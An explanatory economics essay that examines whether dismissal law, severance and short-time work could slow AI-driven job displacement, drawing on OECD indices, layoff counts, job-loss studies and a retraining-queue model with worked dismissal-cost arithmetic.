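# Can labour regulation slow AI job displacement enough to buy adjustment time?

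## Job protection, short-time work and the job losses blamed on AI

Labour regulation governs how employers hire, employ and dismiss people, and two parts of it can affect how fast jobs disappear. Employment protection is the set of laws on when and how an employer may dismiss workers. These laws set the valid reasons for dismissal, the notice and severance pay workers get, whom the employer must consult, and what a court can do afterwards. Short-time work is a scheme in which a firm cuts hours instead of jobs and the state pays part of the lost wages. Governments designed both for other problems, mainly arbitrary dismissal and recessions.

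Rules that make dismissal slow or expensive might have a new use if AI systems take over work faster than the people who did it can retrain and find other jobs. The rules might delay the loss long enough for those people to catch up. They might also do little more than protect people who already have secure jobs, while the loss falls on temporary workers, the unemployed and people looking for a first job. The loss in question is displacement, which means that a machine, an import or an AI system now does work that people used to do. Displacement can happen without a dismissal, which is much of what makes the subject difficult.

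### Hires minus separations

For a firm, an industry or a whole country, the following holds by definition:

change in employment = hires − separations

A separation is any end of a job, whether by dismissal, resignation, retirement or the expiry of a contract.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees. In an ordinary year, 12 resign or retire and the firm replaces them. If an AI system then takes over the work of 10 posts, the firm can reduce its staff to 90 in several ways.

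| What the firm does | Hires | Resignations and retirements | Dismissals | Contracts left to expire | Change in headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses ten people, replaces leavers as usual | 12 | 12 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Dismisses nobody, fills only two of 12 vacancies | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Lets ten temporary contracts lapse, replaces leavers as usual | 12 | 12 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Headcount falls by the same amount either way, but different people are affected. If the firm dismisses ten employees, the law on notice and severance applies to each of them. If it leaves ten vacancies empty instead, the ten people it would have hired keep looking elsewhere and never learn that they missed a job there. Employment protection does not apply to that decision, because nobody has been dismissed.

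Attrition means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave voluntarily. This firm can shed at most 12 posts a year that way. If AI took over 30 posts instead of ten, attrition alone would take two and a half years, or longer if the people who left were not the ones whose work had gone. Dismissal law therefore matters most when AI displaces workers faster than they leave voluntarily.

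National employment figures also combine dismissals and hiring. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that US employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and that unemployment fell to 4%. This net loss could come from heavy dismissals alongside brisk hiring, or from very few dismissals with hardly any hiring.

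### Insiders, outsiders and short-time work

The dismissal cost is everything a dismissal costs the employer, including severance, notice, procedure and the risk of losing in court. The usual economic case for imposing one is that the firm doesn't otherwise bear the full cost of a dismissal, because the state loses tax revenue and pays unemployment benefit. Georgieff (2026) gives this as one of the two reasons for employment protection law, alongside protecting workers against arbitrary dismissal, in *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, a chapter of the yearly employment report of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries).

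Job protection is strongest for workers on permanent contracts. A temporary contract, whether a fixed-term contract with the firm or an agency assignment, is much easier to end. Georgieff finds few or no restrictions anywhere in the OECD on letting a fixed-term contract lapse at its end date. Ending one early is usually at least as hard as dismissing a permanent employee, so employers have reason to wait for the end date. In about a quarter of OECD countries, that wait can be very short, because employers may use any number of very short contracts in a row and stop at virtually any time.

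Economists call workers with protected permanent jobs insiders, and temporary workers, the unemployed and new entrants outsiders. New entrants are people looking for their first job, or their first in a particular occupation. Temporary contracts made up around 15–16% of employees' jobs in Italy, Portugal and Spain in 2024, compared with 12% across the OECD's EU members. Spain's share was between 24% and 27% from 2015 to 2021.

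It is disputed whether strict dismissal law creates this divide. TUAC's *Employment Protection Works*, a brief from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, blames the gap in protection between permanent and temporary contracts, not the level of protection for permanent staff. On that view, a government can keep dismissal law strict so long as it also restricts temporary contracts. Georgieff agrees that strict rules on permanent contracts call for strict rules on temporary ones, but is less confident that having both is enough. Spain already had fairly strict limits on temporary contracts when its share of temporary workers was among the highest in the OECD. This was partly because the rules were unclear and because temporary workers had little reason to take an employer to court when they had few other jobs to go to. Governments have nonetheless moved the way the unions want. The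 OECD's *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (a short policy brief with the same title as the chapter) records that between 2019 and 2025 many countries tightened the rules on temporary contracts and virtually none significantly cut protection for permanent staff.

Short-time work lets firms cut hours instead of jobs. If orders at the 100-person firm drop by a fifth, the firm can put everyone on a four-day week instead of dismissing 20 people, and the state makes up part of the pay for the missing day. This is useful in a recession because the firm still has its trained staff when orders return. The money can be wasted in two ways. Some of it is windfall, public money that pays for a job the firm would have kept anyway. The rest may keep people attached to work that is not coming back. If AI takes over a task for good, the people who did it face a persistent shock, meaning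 a fall in demand for their work that does not reverse.

### How the OECD scores dismissal law

Comparing countries requires some common measure of strictness, and most research uses the OECD's. It runs from 0 (least restrictive) to 6 (most restrictive), and the latest edition describes the law as it stood on 1 January 2025. The score for individual dismissals is the plain average of four parts:

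- the procedure an employer must follow before giving notice
- the length of notice and the amount of severance pay
- how widely the law defines unfair dismissal, and what a court can order
- how easily a worker can bring a claim

Collective dismissals, in which a firm lays off several people at around the same time, get a score of their own. The overall index combines the two:

overall strictness = 5/7 × individual score + 2/7 × collective score

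A hypothetical country that scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the four parts has an individual score of 2.5. If its collective score is 3, its overall score is about 2.6. Within the part on notice and severance, severance counts slightly more than notice, on the reasoning that a worker under notice still produces something in return for their wages.

The English-speaking common-law countries all fall in the less strict half of the OECD, and about two-thirds of the EU's civil-law members fall in the stricter half. Six countries show the range, with details from Georgieff.

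| Country | Strictness for permanent staff, 2025 | A rule that shows the difference |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Among the least strict | No required pay after notice of an individual dismissal at four years' service |
| United Kingdom | Less strict half | Unfair-dismissal claims generally open only after 24 months in the job |
| Denmark | Low for individual dismissals | The worker alone must prove that a dismissal was unfair |
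| Netherlands | Stricter half | Every dismissal needs prior approval from the employment service or a court |
| France | Stricter half | Severance is due even when a fixed-term contract simply ends |
| Spain | Stricter half | The same, and employers may use temporary contracts only for temporary needs |

The index leaves out how long labour courts take and how easily workers can reach them, partly because comparable data do not exist. Its component scores can also mislead. The United States scores high on enforcement because workers there may have more than two years to file a claim, although the law gives them few grounds for one. A country's ranking is a fair guide to how much a dismissal costs on paper, but a poorer guide to the consequences employers fear in practice.

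For a worker with four years' service, the OECD average is 1.3 months of notice and 1.1 months of severance pay. At 20 years' service, notice is about twice as long and severance pay more than three times as high. Before an employer can give notice, the required procedure takes an average of nine days for an individual dismissal on economic grounds and 30 days for a mass dismissal. Together, procedure and notice delay the departure of a typical four-year employee in a mass dismissal by a little over two months. Severance pay makes dismissal more expensive but does not lengthen this delay. If employment protection is to delay displacement by years, most of the delay therefore has to come from firms deciding not to dismiss workers because of the expense.

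### Fewer losses, slower losses or different losers

Suppose AI takes over 30 of the 100 jobs in the example and, without regulation, the firm would dismiss 30 people at once. A rule that makes dismissal more expensive could change this outcome in three different ways.

Job protection could reduce the total loss. Given the cost of dismissing 30 people, the firm might retrain ten of them for other work and end up with 80 employees instead of 70. Job protection could also spread the same loss over more years. If the firm cuts ten posts at the start of each of three years, it still ends at 70, but its workers keep 30 more years of employment in total than if it had cut all 30 posts at once. Or job protection could shift the loss to other people. The firm could reach 70 just as quickly by letting temporary contracts run out and ending graduate recruitment, while its permanent staff keep their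 jobs.

A study that counts only dismissals would record all three as successes. Telling them apart requires data on how many people the firm employs several years later, how it reached that number, and who those employees are.

Evidence on total employment alone cannot settle the matter. Wiese, Jalles and de Haan (2025), who studied reforms that tightened labour law in 25 OECD countries, note that theory gives no clear prediction, because higher firing costs discourage both hiring and layoffs. TUAC holds that in practice the two effects largely cancel, so job protection affects how labour markets adjust rather than how many people have jobs. TUAC represents trade unions and has a stake in this argument, but both sides accept that hiring falls along with firing. Georgieff cites many studies in which dismissal rules reduce layoffs, hiring and voluntary resignations.

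Unions offer reassurance that job protection leaves total employment unchanged because fewer dismissals are offset by less hiring. That is a good answer to the charge that job protection causes mass unemployment, but it is less reassuring about AI displacement, because the people who escape dismissal are not the same people who go unhired. An unchanged total is what we would expect if protection had shifted the loss from existing employees to job seekers.

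### What employers blame on AI

A widely quoted figure for US job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers have announced and records the reasons they gave. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts. The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694.

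Total announced job cuts fell, while those attributed to AI rose. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's own account, gives a total of 692,510 for the first 11 months of 2026, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92%. AI's share of the total was under 5% in 2025, and it rose so steeply partly because other cuts fell. Had other cuts stayed at their 2025 level, AI would have accounted for about 11%. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI equal fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million US payroll jobs.

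The count is a weak measure of displacement, but it has more than doubled and spread beyond technology companies, and both changes deserve attention. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts for all reasons in November 2026, their highest monthly total on record. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, named insurers and consumer-products makers among those now citing AI.

The Challenger count of job cuts attributed to AI records plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. An announcement like that is counted in a single month, although the jobs go over several years, perhaps with few dismissals, so a handful of them can swing the series. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the same data, puts the AI-attributed cuts at 20,992 in November, more than 16 times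 the October figure. That rise is too large to reflect a one-month improvement in AI's ability to replace workers. The total for all reasons varies much less, though it still fell from 153,074 in October 2025 to 71,321 the following month, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

The reasons employers give are also suspect. A company that overhired, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient with AI. On an official form, it probably has an incentive not to mention AI. Since 2025 New York has asked employers to disclose on mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part, and Giella reports that no notice cited it in the first year. Either AI played no part in those layoffs or employers did not report it. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), a trade-press article from October, likewise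 found that labour data did not support what employers were saying.

The true number may be lower than 142,393 for these reasons, but it may also be higher, because the count leaves out posts that firms cut by not replacing people who leave. The 100-person firm that filled only two of its 12 vacancies would have lost ten posts to AI and added nothing to the count. Only studies that follow hiring as well as dismissals can give a better estimate. A count of announced cuts would miss more in a country with strict dismissal law, where firms have more reason to shrink by attrition. It could stay low there even if work disappeared just as fast.

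## Why the speed of job loss matters

Rules that only postpone job losses would still have some value, because workers earn wages in the meantime, as the staff of the 100-person firm did when it spread its cuts over three years. If retraining places and suitable vacancies are scarce, workers may also recover better when they lose their jobs a few at a time rather than all at once.

### What displaced workers lose

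Losing a long-held job usually costs a worker far more than a few months' pay. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records to compare the earnings of men who left a firm during a mass layoff with those of similar men who kept their jobs. The men who left were aged 50 or under and had worked at the firm for at least three years. In the first year, their shortfall was 25% of previous earnings if they lost their jobs in an expansion and 39% if they lost them in a recession. Ten to 20 years later, the shortfalls were still about 10% and 15–20%, respectively.

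Davis and von Wachter added up 20 years of lost earnings, discounted at 5% a year. The total was 1.4 years of previous earnings for workers laid off when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%. This is good evidence that job loss hurts more when unemployment is high, but only indirect evidence about AI. Demand for nearly all kinds of labour falls in a recession, whereas AI might displace some workers while other employers keep hiring. US unemployment is 4%, so workers displaced now face the milder conditions, unless AI itself pushes unemployment up.

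These figures describe long-serving employees, and most job losses are less serious. US employers laid off an average of 7% of their workers each quarter between 1990 and 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, of those layoffs caused little hardship.

Job loss caused by technology seems to be one of the worse kinds. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lack the skills now required in their old occupation move to lower-paid occupations that still use the skills they have. Braxton and Taska report the largest losses in occupations where job adverts had added computer and software requirements fastest. Goldman Sachs economists reached a similar view from four decades of US data, according to Fortune (2026). They found that workers displaced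 by technology can take most of a decade to recover, although recent graduates may cope better.

The cost of job loss also depends heavily on the country. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) applied the same definitions to employment records from seven European countries. They matched workers who lost a long-term job in a mass layoff with similar workers who did not.

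| Country | Earnings after one year | Earnings after five years | Share in work after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points |

The main difference is whether people work again. In Italy, Portugal and Spain, permanent withdrawal accounts for about 75–80% of the employment loss. Between 15% and 25% of people who lost their jobs there in 2010 had not returned to work five years later.

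Strict dismissal law doesn't explain this pattern by itself. Spain and France are both in the stricter half of the OECD, yet French losses are close to Danish ones. Spain's data also start only in 2007, so they are weighted heavily towards the financial crisis and its aftermath. VATT (2022), a Finnish economic research institute that took part in the study, suggests that labour market policies could narrow the gap between countries. That is plausible, but seven countries are too few to separate the effect of such policies from the other differences between Denmark and Spain.

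The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. Bertheau and colleagues found that it can double if researchers compare displaced workers only with people who stayed with the same employer throughout. Davis and von Wachter's comparison group had to stay with the same employer for three years, so their totals may be somewhat high.

All these studies follow people who lost a job, so they miss the losses of people who are not hired when a firm shrinks by attrition.

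### A queue for retraining

Adjustment capacity is the number of displaced workers an economy can retrain and place in new jobs each year. It depends on resources such as instructors, training places and help with moving house, none of which can expand quickly. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) builds a model around this limit. AI eventually takes over the same amount of work in every version of the model, and only the speed changes.

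Adoption follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. If *a* is the fraction of eventual adoption that has already happened, then

yearly growth in *a* = κ × *a* × (1 − *a*)

where κ (kappa) sets the speed. Growth is slow at first, fastest when adoption is half complete, and slow again near the end. The move from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/κ years.

Each step in adoption displaces workers. If ι (iota) is the share of all work that AI eventually takes over, then

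share of the workforce displaced per year = ι × κ × *a* × (1 − *a*)

The rate of displacement depends on ι, the share of the workforce displaced at full adoption, and κ, the speed of adoption. It peaks at ικ/4 when adoption (*a*) reaches 50%, because *a* × (1 − *a*) is then a quarter. Levy Yeyati sets ι at 35% and starts with adoption at 10%, which leaves 31.5% of the workforce still to be displaced. With a higher κ, the same displacement happens in fewer years.

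Displaced workers then join a queue. Let *U* be the number in the queue, *Z* the adjustment capacity and ρ (rho) the rate at which people finish when there is no crowding:

workers placed in new jobs per year = *Z* × (1 − e^(−ρ*U*/*Z*))

The number of people placed rises almost in proportion to the queue while the queue is short, then levels off near *Z* as the queue grows. US training records suggest a ρ of 1.26 a year, or about nine and a half months per person. The next table applies the formula to an economy that can place at most 26 people a year per 1,000 in the workforce, about the capacity in Levy Yeyati's main case.

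| People in the queue, per 1,000 workers | Placed per year | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 year |
| 50 | 24 | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 26 | 3.8 years |

A queue ten times as long produces only 2.6 times as many placements, and each person in it waits nearly four times as long.

Each worker in the queue occasionally gets a chance to leave the labour force with support, such as disability insurance or a pension, and takes it if it is worth more to them than staying. A long wait makes staying less attractive, and so do lower wages in the jobs they are training for. Those wages fall for a while when many retrained workers arrive together.

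### What a faster transition costs

Levy Yeyati's main comparison is between a slow path, with κ at 0.30, and a fast one, with κ at 1.

| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same, with half the adjustment capacity | 24.4% | 45.3% |

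AI displaces 315 of every 1,000 workers on both the slow and fast paths. About 25 of those 315 leave the labour force persistently on the slow path, compared with about 82 on the fast path.

Levy Yeyati tuned the model to produce 8.0% on the slow path, because about 8% of displaced workers in a January 2024 US survey appeared to have left the labour force. The survey interviewed people only once, so it can't show how many left for good. The model's finding is the rise from 8.0% to 26.0%, not the 8.0% itself.

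The fast path also brings the productivity gain forward, and a large enough gain would offset the extra exits from the labour force and the longer waits. In the main case, the fast path yields more market output only if AI raises labour productivity by at least 12.0% by the time adoption is complete. Exits account for about 8.1 points of that threshold and time in the queue for 3.8.

The threshold for welfare is lower, at 7.2%, because people place some value on time outside work. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58% of the earnings they give up, based on an experiment in which job applicants chose between combinations of pay and hours. The welfare measure gives no extra weight to displaced workers, although they bear most of the cost. Giving more weight to a dollar lost by a displaced worker than to a dollar gained by a shareholder would raise the threshold above 7.2%.

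It is uncertain whether AI will meet these thresholds. Levy Yeyati compares them with OECD estimates from 2024, which imply gains of 4.1% to 9.4% over ten years. The top of that range meets the welfare threshold but not the output threshold. Goldman Sachs's baseline forecast of a 15% gain, reported in January by Fortune (2026), would meet both. These comparisons overstate the case for speed, because the model's thresholds refer to gains after subtracting the cost of the technology and the accompanying reorganisation.

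### The assumptions behind the numbers

The welfare threshold depends most on assumptions about how much work AI eventually takes over and how much time outside work is worth. The threshold is 7.2% if AI takes over 35% of work, 3.8% if it takes over 25%, and 9.9% if it takes over 45%. It is 9.5% if time outside work is worth 30% of lost earnings, and 6.1% if that time is worth 72%. Most of the other changes Levy Yeyati tried left the threshold close to 7.2%.

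The assumed 35% may be too high. The model treats every unit of automated work as a displaced worker, but a firm that automates a quarter of someone's tasks may keep that person for the other three-quarters. Goldman Sachs allows for this, estimating that AI could automate 25% of work hours but displace only 6–7% of jobs. A later Goldman estimate, reported by the Miami Herald, is about 15 million US workers displaced over a decade, or roughly 9% of payroll jobs. If ι were 9% instead of 35%, displacement on the fast path would peak at about 2.3% of the workforce a year. This is below the capacity in Levy Yeyati's main case, so the queue would stay fairly short.

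Actual displacement so far also appears to be well below the model's slow path. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimates that AI reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, or just under 200,000 in total. In the model, a US-sized economy would displace around 1.5 million people a year even at the start of the slow path. Goldman's figure is net of jobs that AI helped to create, so more people were displaced than it shows, but the total would have to be about eight times the net figure to match the model.

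Capacity is the weakest part of the model, because nobody has measured it. Levy Yeyati sets it equal to peak displacement on the slow path, which is 2.6% of the workforce a year, or about four million people in the United States. The main federal training programme trained only 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 programme year, but most people who lose a job find another without its help. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, according to the Miami Herald article. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs argues that a 5% rise in the pace of job creation would absorb everyone AI displaces.

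But ordinary job turnover is a poor guide to adjustment capacity. Many of those 30 million jobs go to people who move between similar jobs with skills that employers still want. Braxton and Taska's results suggest that people whose skills have lost their value have a much harder time, even when total hiring is high. The capacity for such workers probably lies between the training programme's numbers and Briggs's, but that range is too wide to settle whether the fast path would exceed it.

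Delay helps most in a country that can retrain a fair number of people but not all of them at once. With twice the retraining capacity of the main case, the welfare threshold falls to 3.4%. With half the capacity, it rises to 9.0%, but with a sixth it falls back to 7.6%. When capacity is very scarce, many workers leave the labour force even on the slow path, so delay prevents fewer exits.

### Why firms may automate too fast

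Firms have little reason to slow down on their own, because other people bear much of the cost of haste. In Levy Yeyati's main case, one extra worker displaced at the peak of the slow path costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years, and the other 1.29 fall on everyone else in the queue, who must wait longer. Five years after the peak, the cost to others has fallen to 0.46 years, partly because the queue is shorter and partly because the calculation discounts later losses. A firm that ignores the cost to others may automate at the peak even when society would gain more if it waited.

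Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar conclusion using a model without a retraining queue, in which displaced workers take time to move to new work and cannot borrow freely while they do. Suppose automation costs a worker $20,000 this year but makes the economy productive enough to pay her $30,000 more over the following decade. She comes out ahead if she can borrow against those later earnings. Otherwise, she may have to miss rent payments or sell her house now, and higher wages eight years later do not undo that. Firms ignore this harm when they decide how quickly to automate.

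Firms therefore automate too fast even by the standard of efficiency, so a government indifferent to inequality would still want to slow them down. Beraja and Zorzi find that the best speed is "considerably lower" than the one firms choose, and that slowing down brings "meaningful" welfare gains. Their 2022 working paper put those gains at 4%, but the abstract of the published version no longer gives that number, so it can't be taken as the final estimate. The working paper also found important gains from slower automation when the government already provides generous social insurance.

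Severance pay looks more useful as a source of cash than as a way to delay layoffs, because it reaches workers when they are least able to borrow. But the amounts are small compared with the loss. Four years' service earns about a month's pay in the average OECD country, while the displaced men in Davis and von Wachter's study lost well over a year's earnings even when the economy was strong.

### The price of delay

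Slower adoption makes everyone wait longer for higher productivity. Under Levy Yeyati's assumptions, the slow path gives up the equivalent of about six years of the full gain compared with the fast one, before discounting. If the gain is 7.2%, that is worth a little over 40% of one year's output. A larger gain would increase this loss without changing the cost of displacement. The case for delay is therefore stronger the more people AI displaces and the less it raises productivity.

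It also matters whether a technology's use or its improvement slows, a distinction Lehr and Restrepo (2024) draw in *Optimal Gradualism*. They study workers temporarily stuck in jobs that machines or imports have made less valuable. Using US data on the automation of routine jobs, they estimate that only 2.7% of affected workers moved to unaffected work each year, excluding retirees. Incomes in the affected jobs fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until 2025 to recover in the model.

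Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a tax of 7.5–10% on the automating technology, later phased out, would have been worthwhile. They find no gain from slower technological progress itself, even where no such tax exists. A small tax deters only barely profitable uses of the technology, so little output is lost, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower progress makes every use of the technology more expensive and raises no revenue.

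Lehr and Restrepo's third case is Colombia, which decided in 1990 to open its economy to imports and cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years. In their model, the best policy would still have had tariffs at a quarter of their original level ten years after the reform began. The sudden cut would have been right only if about 20% of affected workers moved to other work each year, and they estimate that about 3% did.

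Slowing adoption is also only a second-best policy in Lehr and Restrepo's model. If a government could identify the people a technology had harmed and pay them directly, it would have no reason to slow adoption. In practice this is difficult. They cite an estimate that a US programme for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one cent for each dollar of lost income.

The papers by Levy Yeyati and by Beraja and Zorzi give good reasons to value slower adoption, but neither shows that dismissal law would slow it. In Levy Yeyati's model, the speed of adoption is an assumption that no policy affects. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government slows automation with a tax. Firms that automate and simply stop hiring still pay this tax, but they would avoid a dismissal cost.

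Dismissal law could have opposing effects in a model where people queue for jobs. It might slow the rate at which people join the queue, but higher dismissal costs also tend to reduce hiring, which is how people leave it. If hiring fell enough, the people already waiting would wait longer, and more of them would give up.

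## How dismissal costs change a firm's decision to replace a worker

Suppose an AI system can do all the work of one employee. If dismissal were free, the firm would switch as soon as the AI became cheaper than the employee. A dismissal cost delays the switch, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### When dismissal becomes worthwhile

Let *W* be the worker's yearly cost and *c* the yearly cost of the AI that could do the same work. *F* is the dismissal cost, *r* the interest rate and *q* the chance that the worker leaves voluntarily in a given year. Assume for now that *c* only falls, and that the AI takes over the post if the worker leaves.

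For each year the firm puts off the dismissal, it pays *W* instead of *c*, which costs it *W* − *c*. In return it keeps *F* for another year and earns interest of *rF*. The worker may also resign during the year, in which case the firm never pays *F*, and that chance is worth *qF* on average. The firm therefore dismisses the worker once

*W* − *c* > (*r* + *q*)*F*

For example, a firm might employ a worker who costs $60,000 a year and would cost another $60,000 to dismiss. The interest rate is 8%, and the worker has a 10% chance of leaving each year. Waiting a year to dismiss the worker saves $4,800 in interest and an average of $6,000 in dismissal costs, or $10,800 altogether. The firm therefore dismisses the worker when the AI costs less than $49,200 a year. Without a dismissal cost, it would have done so at $60,000, so the delay is the time the AI's annual cost, *c*, takes to fall from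 $60,000 to $49,200.

| Dismissal cost | AI cost at which the firm dismisses | Delay if AI costs halve every year | Delay if AI costs fall 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $57,840 | 0.6 months | 4.2 months |
| $60,000 | $49,200 | 3.4 months | 1.9 years |
| $120,000 | $38,400 | 7.7 months | 4.2 years |

The delay depends more on how fast AI gets cheaper than on the law. Doubling the dismissal cost roughly doubles the delay, but the delay is more than six times as long when AI costs fall by 10% a year as when they halve each year.

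A dismissal cost of a full year's pay is also higher than the law usually requires. Average notice and severance in the OECD come to 2.4 months' pay after four years' service, which is closer to the first row of the table. Legal fees and the risk of losing in court can add a lot to that, but the firm still gets some work out of an employee under notice.

A lower quit rate shortens the delay. If the worker had only a 2% chance of leaving each year, the firm would gain less by waiting and would dismiss once the AI's cost fell to $54,000. The delay would fall from 3.4 months to 1.8 months if AI costs halved each year, and from 1.9 years to one year if they fell by 10% a year. For a given dismissal cost, the rule therefore delays dismissal longest for workers who were likely to leave anyway. Long-serving staff, who lose most from dismissal, tend to be the least likely to resign. Severance pay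 that rises with service counteracts this by making them more expensive to dismiss.

The firm also gains little by waiting. If AI costs halve every year, waiting the full 3.4 months leaves it only about $1,500 better off than dismissing the worker on the first day. If they fall 10% a year, waiting is worth about $8,800. A firm that wanted to reorganise a whole department at once might reasonably ignore the $1,500.

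### How fast AI gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen 13-fold a year. Their article summarises work by Epoch AI, a research group that looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. If *c* fell 13-fold a year, a dismissal cost of $60,000 would delay dismissal by only about four weeks.

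Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches that level, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. By the time a firm is ready to use AI for a routine job, the cost may therefore be falling much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

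Other ways of measuring prices also give slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses list prices per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge. It estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though other reasonable methods give 29% to 59%. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score, whereas Zhu averages over the whole range of models on sale. If *c* fell by 40% a year, the $60,000 dismissal cost would delay dismissal by just under five months.

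An employer cares more about the price of a completed task than the price of a token, because a model that is cheap per token can be expensive to use if it needs many more of them. Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had fallen. The available token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so this mostly reflects a limit of the data and isn't evidence that the price stayed flat.

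Token prices are only one part of *c*. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) also counts the costs of implementation, monitoring and compliance, which can be substantial. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) adds the cost of making a system accurate enough for the job. That cost can be so high that the cheapest choice is to automate only some of the work, or none.

Suppose the AI that could replace our $60,000 worker costs $20,000 in model use and $40,000 in checking, software and staff time. Even if the cost of model use fell 13-fold a year, *c* would stay above $40,000 unless the other costs fell too. If they didn't, a firm with a dismissal cost of $60,000 would still dismiss the worker after about three and a half months. With a dismissal cost of $120,000, it would keep the worker, because *c* would never fall to the firm's threshold of $38,400.

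So the same law can have almost no effect on one job and preserve another for years. It has the most effect where AI would save the firm only a little, so society gives up little output by keeping the worker. Where AI costs a tenth of the wage, a dismissal cost of two years' pay won't stop the firm from replacing the worker.

### Waiting to find out whether AI works

The reasoning so far applies to a firm that knows the AI can do the job. A firm that isn't sure has another reason to wait. *Uncertainty and Unemployment* (2016) describes the general idea, which economists call the option value of waiting. When a decision is expensive to reverse and the future is unclear, it is better to put the decision off until more is known.

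Suppose the AI's cost has fallen to $40,000, below the $49,200 threshold. If the firm dismisses the worker today, it pays $60,000 and saves $20,000 in the first year, for a net cost of $40,000. If it waits a year, there is a 90% chance that the worker is still there and the firm has to pay the $60,000 then. After discounting, waiting costs $50,000 on average, so a firm that is certain about the AI dismisses the worker now.

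Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI will not be good enough, and that a year's trial will show whether it is. A firm that waits will pay for a dismissal only if the trial succeeds, so the expected cost of waiting falls to $35,000, which makes waiting cheaper than immediate dismissal. This calculation is biased towards immediate dismissal, because it counts a full year's savings even if the AI fails and leaves out the cost of rehiring. Even so, waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of failure is above 20%.

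Many firms probably have doubts of that size. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, according to *Our latest work*, its list of publications. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest on public sale. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. But Epoch AI is one small research organisation with demanding work, and an insurer processing claims might find the same models good enough.

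Firms' doubts about AI may also not last. If a new model clearly proves good enough, many firms would lose their reason to wait at about the same time. Dismissals that would otherwise have been spread out could then happen all at once, which is the worst pattern for workers who have to queue for retraining.

*Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (Bentolila and Bertola, 1990) sets out the standard model of employment decisions under this kind of uncertainty. Demand for a firm's product rises and falls unpredictably, and the firm pays a fixed amount for each person it hires or dismisses. Cutting staff in a downturn turns out to be a mistake if demand soon recovers, but so does keeping them if demand continues to fall. The firm therefore hires or dismisses people only when demand changes a lot. The more uncertain demand is, the longer the firm waits.

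Bentolila and Bertola find that firing costs reduce firing more than they reduce hiring, and slightly raise average employment in the long run. This is the best theoretical case that dismissal law could preserve jobs as well as delay their loss.

Their model also fits a less encouraging case. In his doctoral thesis, *Adjustment Costs and Dynamic Factor Demands*, which contains an early version of the joint work, Bertola (1988) applied it to the four large European economies after the first oil shock. Growth there had become slower and less certain. Firms hired and dismissed very few people, but employment fell a long way because they didn't replace those who left.

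### The same cost at the moment of hiring

A firm that hires someone may later have to pay *F* to dismiss them. How much this discourages hiring depends on how soon the firm expects to pay. The following table uses the same $60,000 worker and $60,000 dismissal cost, and assumes the firm expects AI to take over the job after a given number of years.

| Years until AI takes over the post | Chance that the worker is still there | Expected dismissal cost in today's money | As a share of wages until then |
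|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | $41,700 | 35% |
| 5 | 59% | $24,100 | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | $9,700 | 2% |

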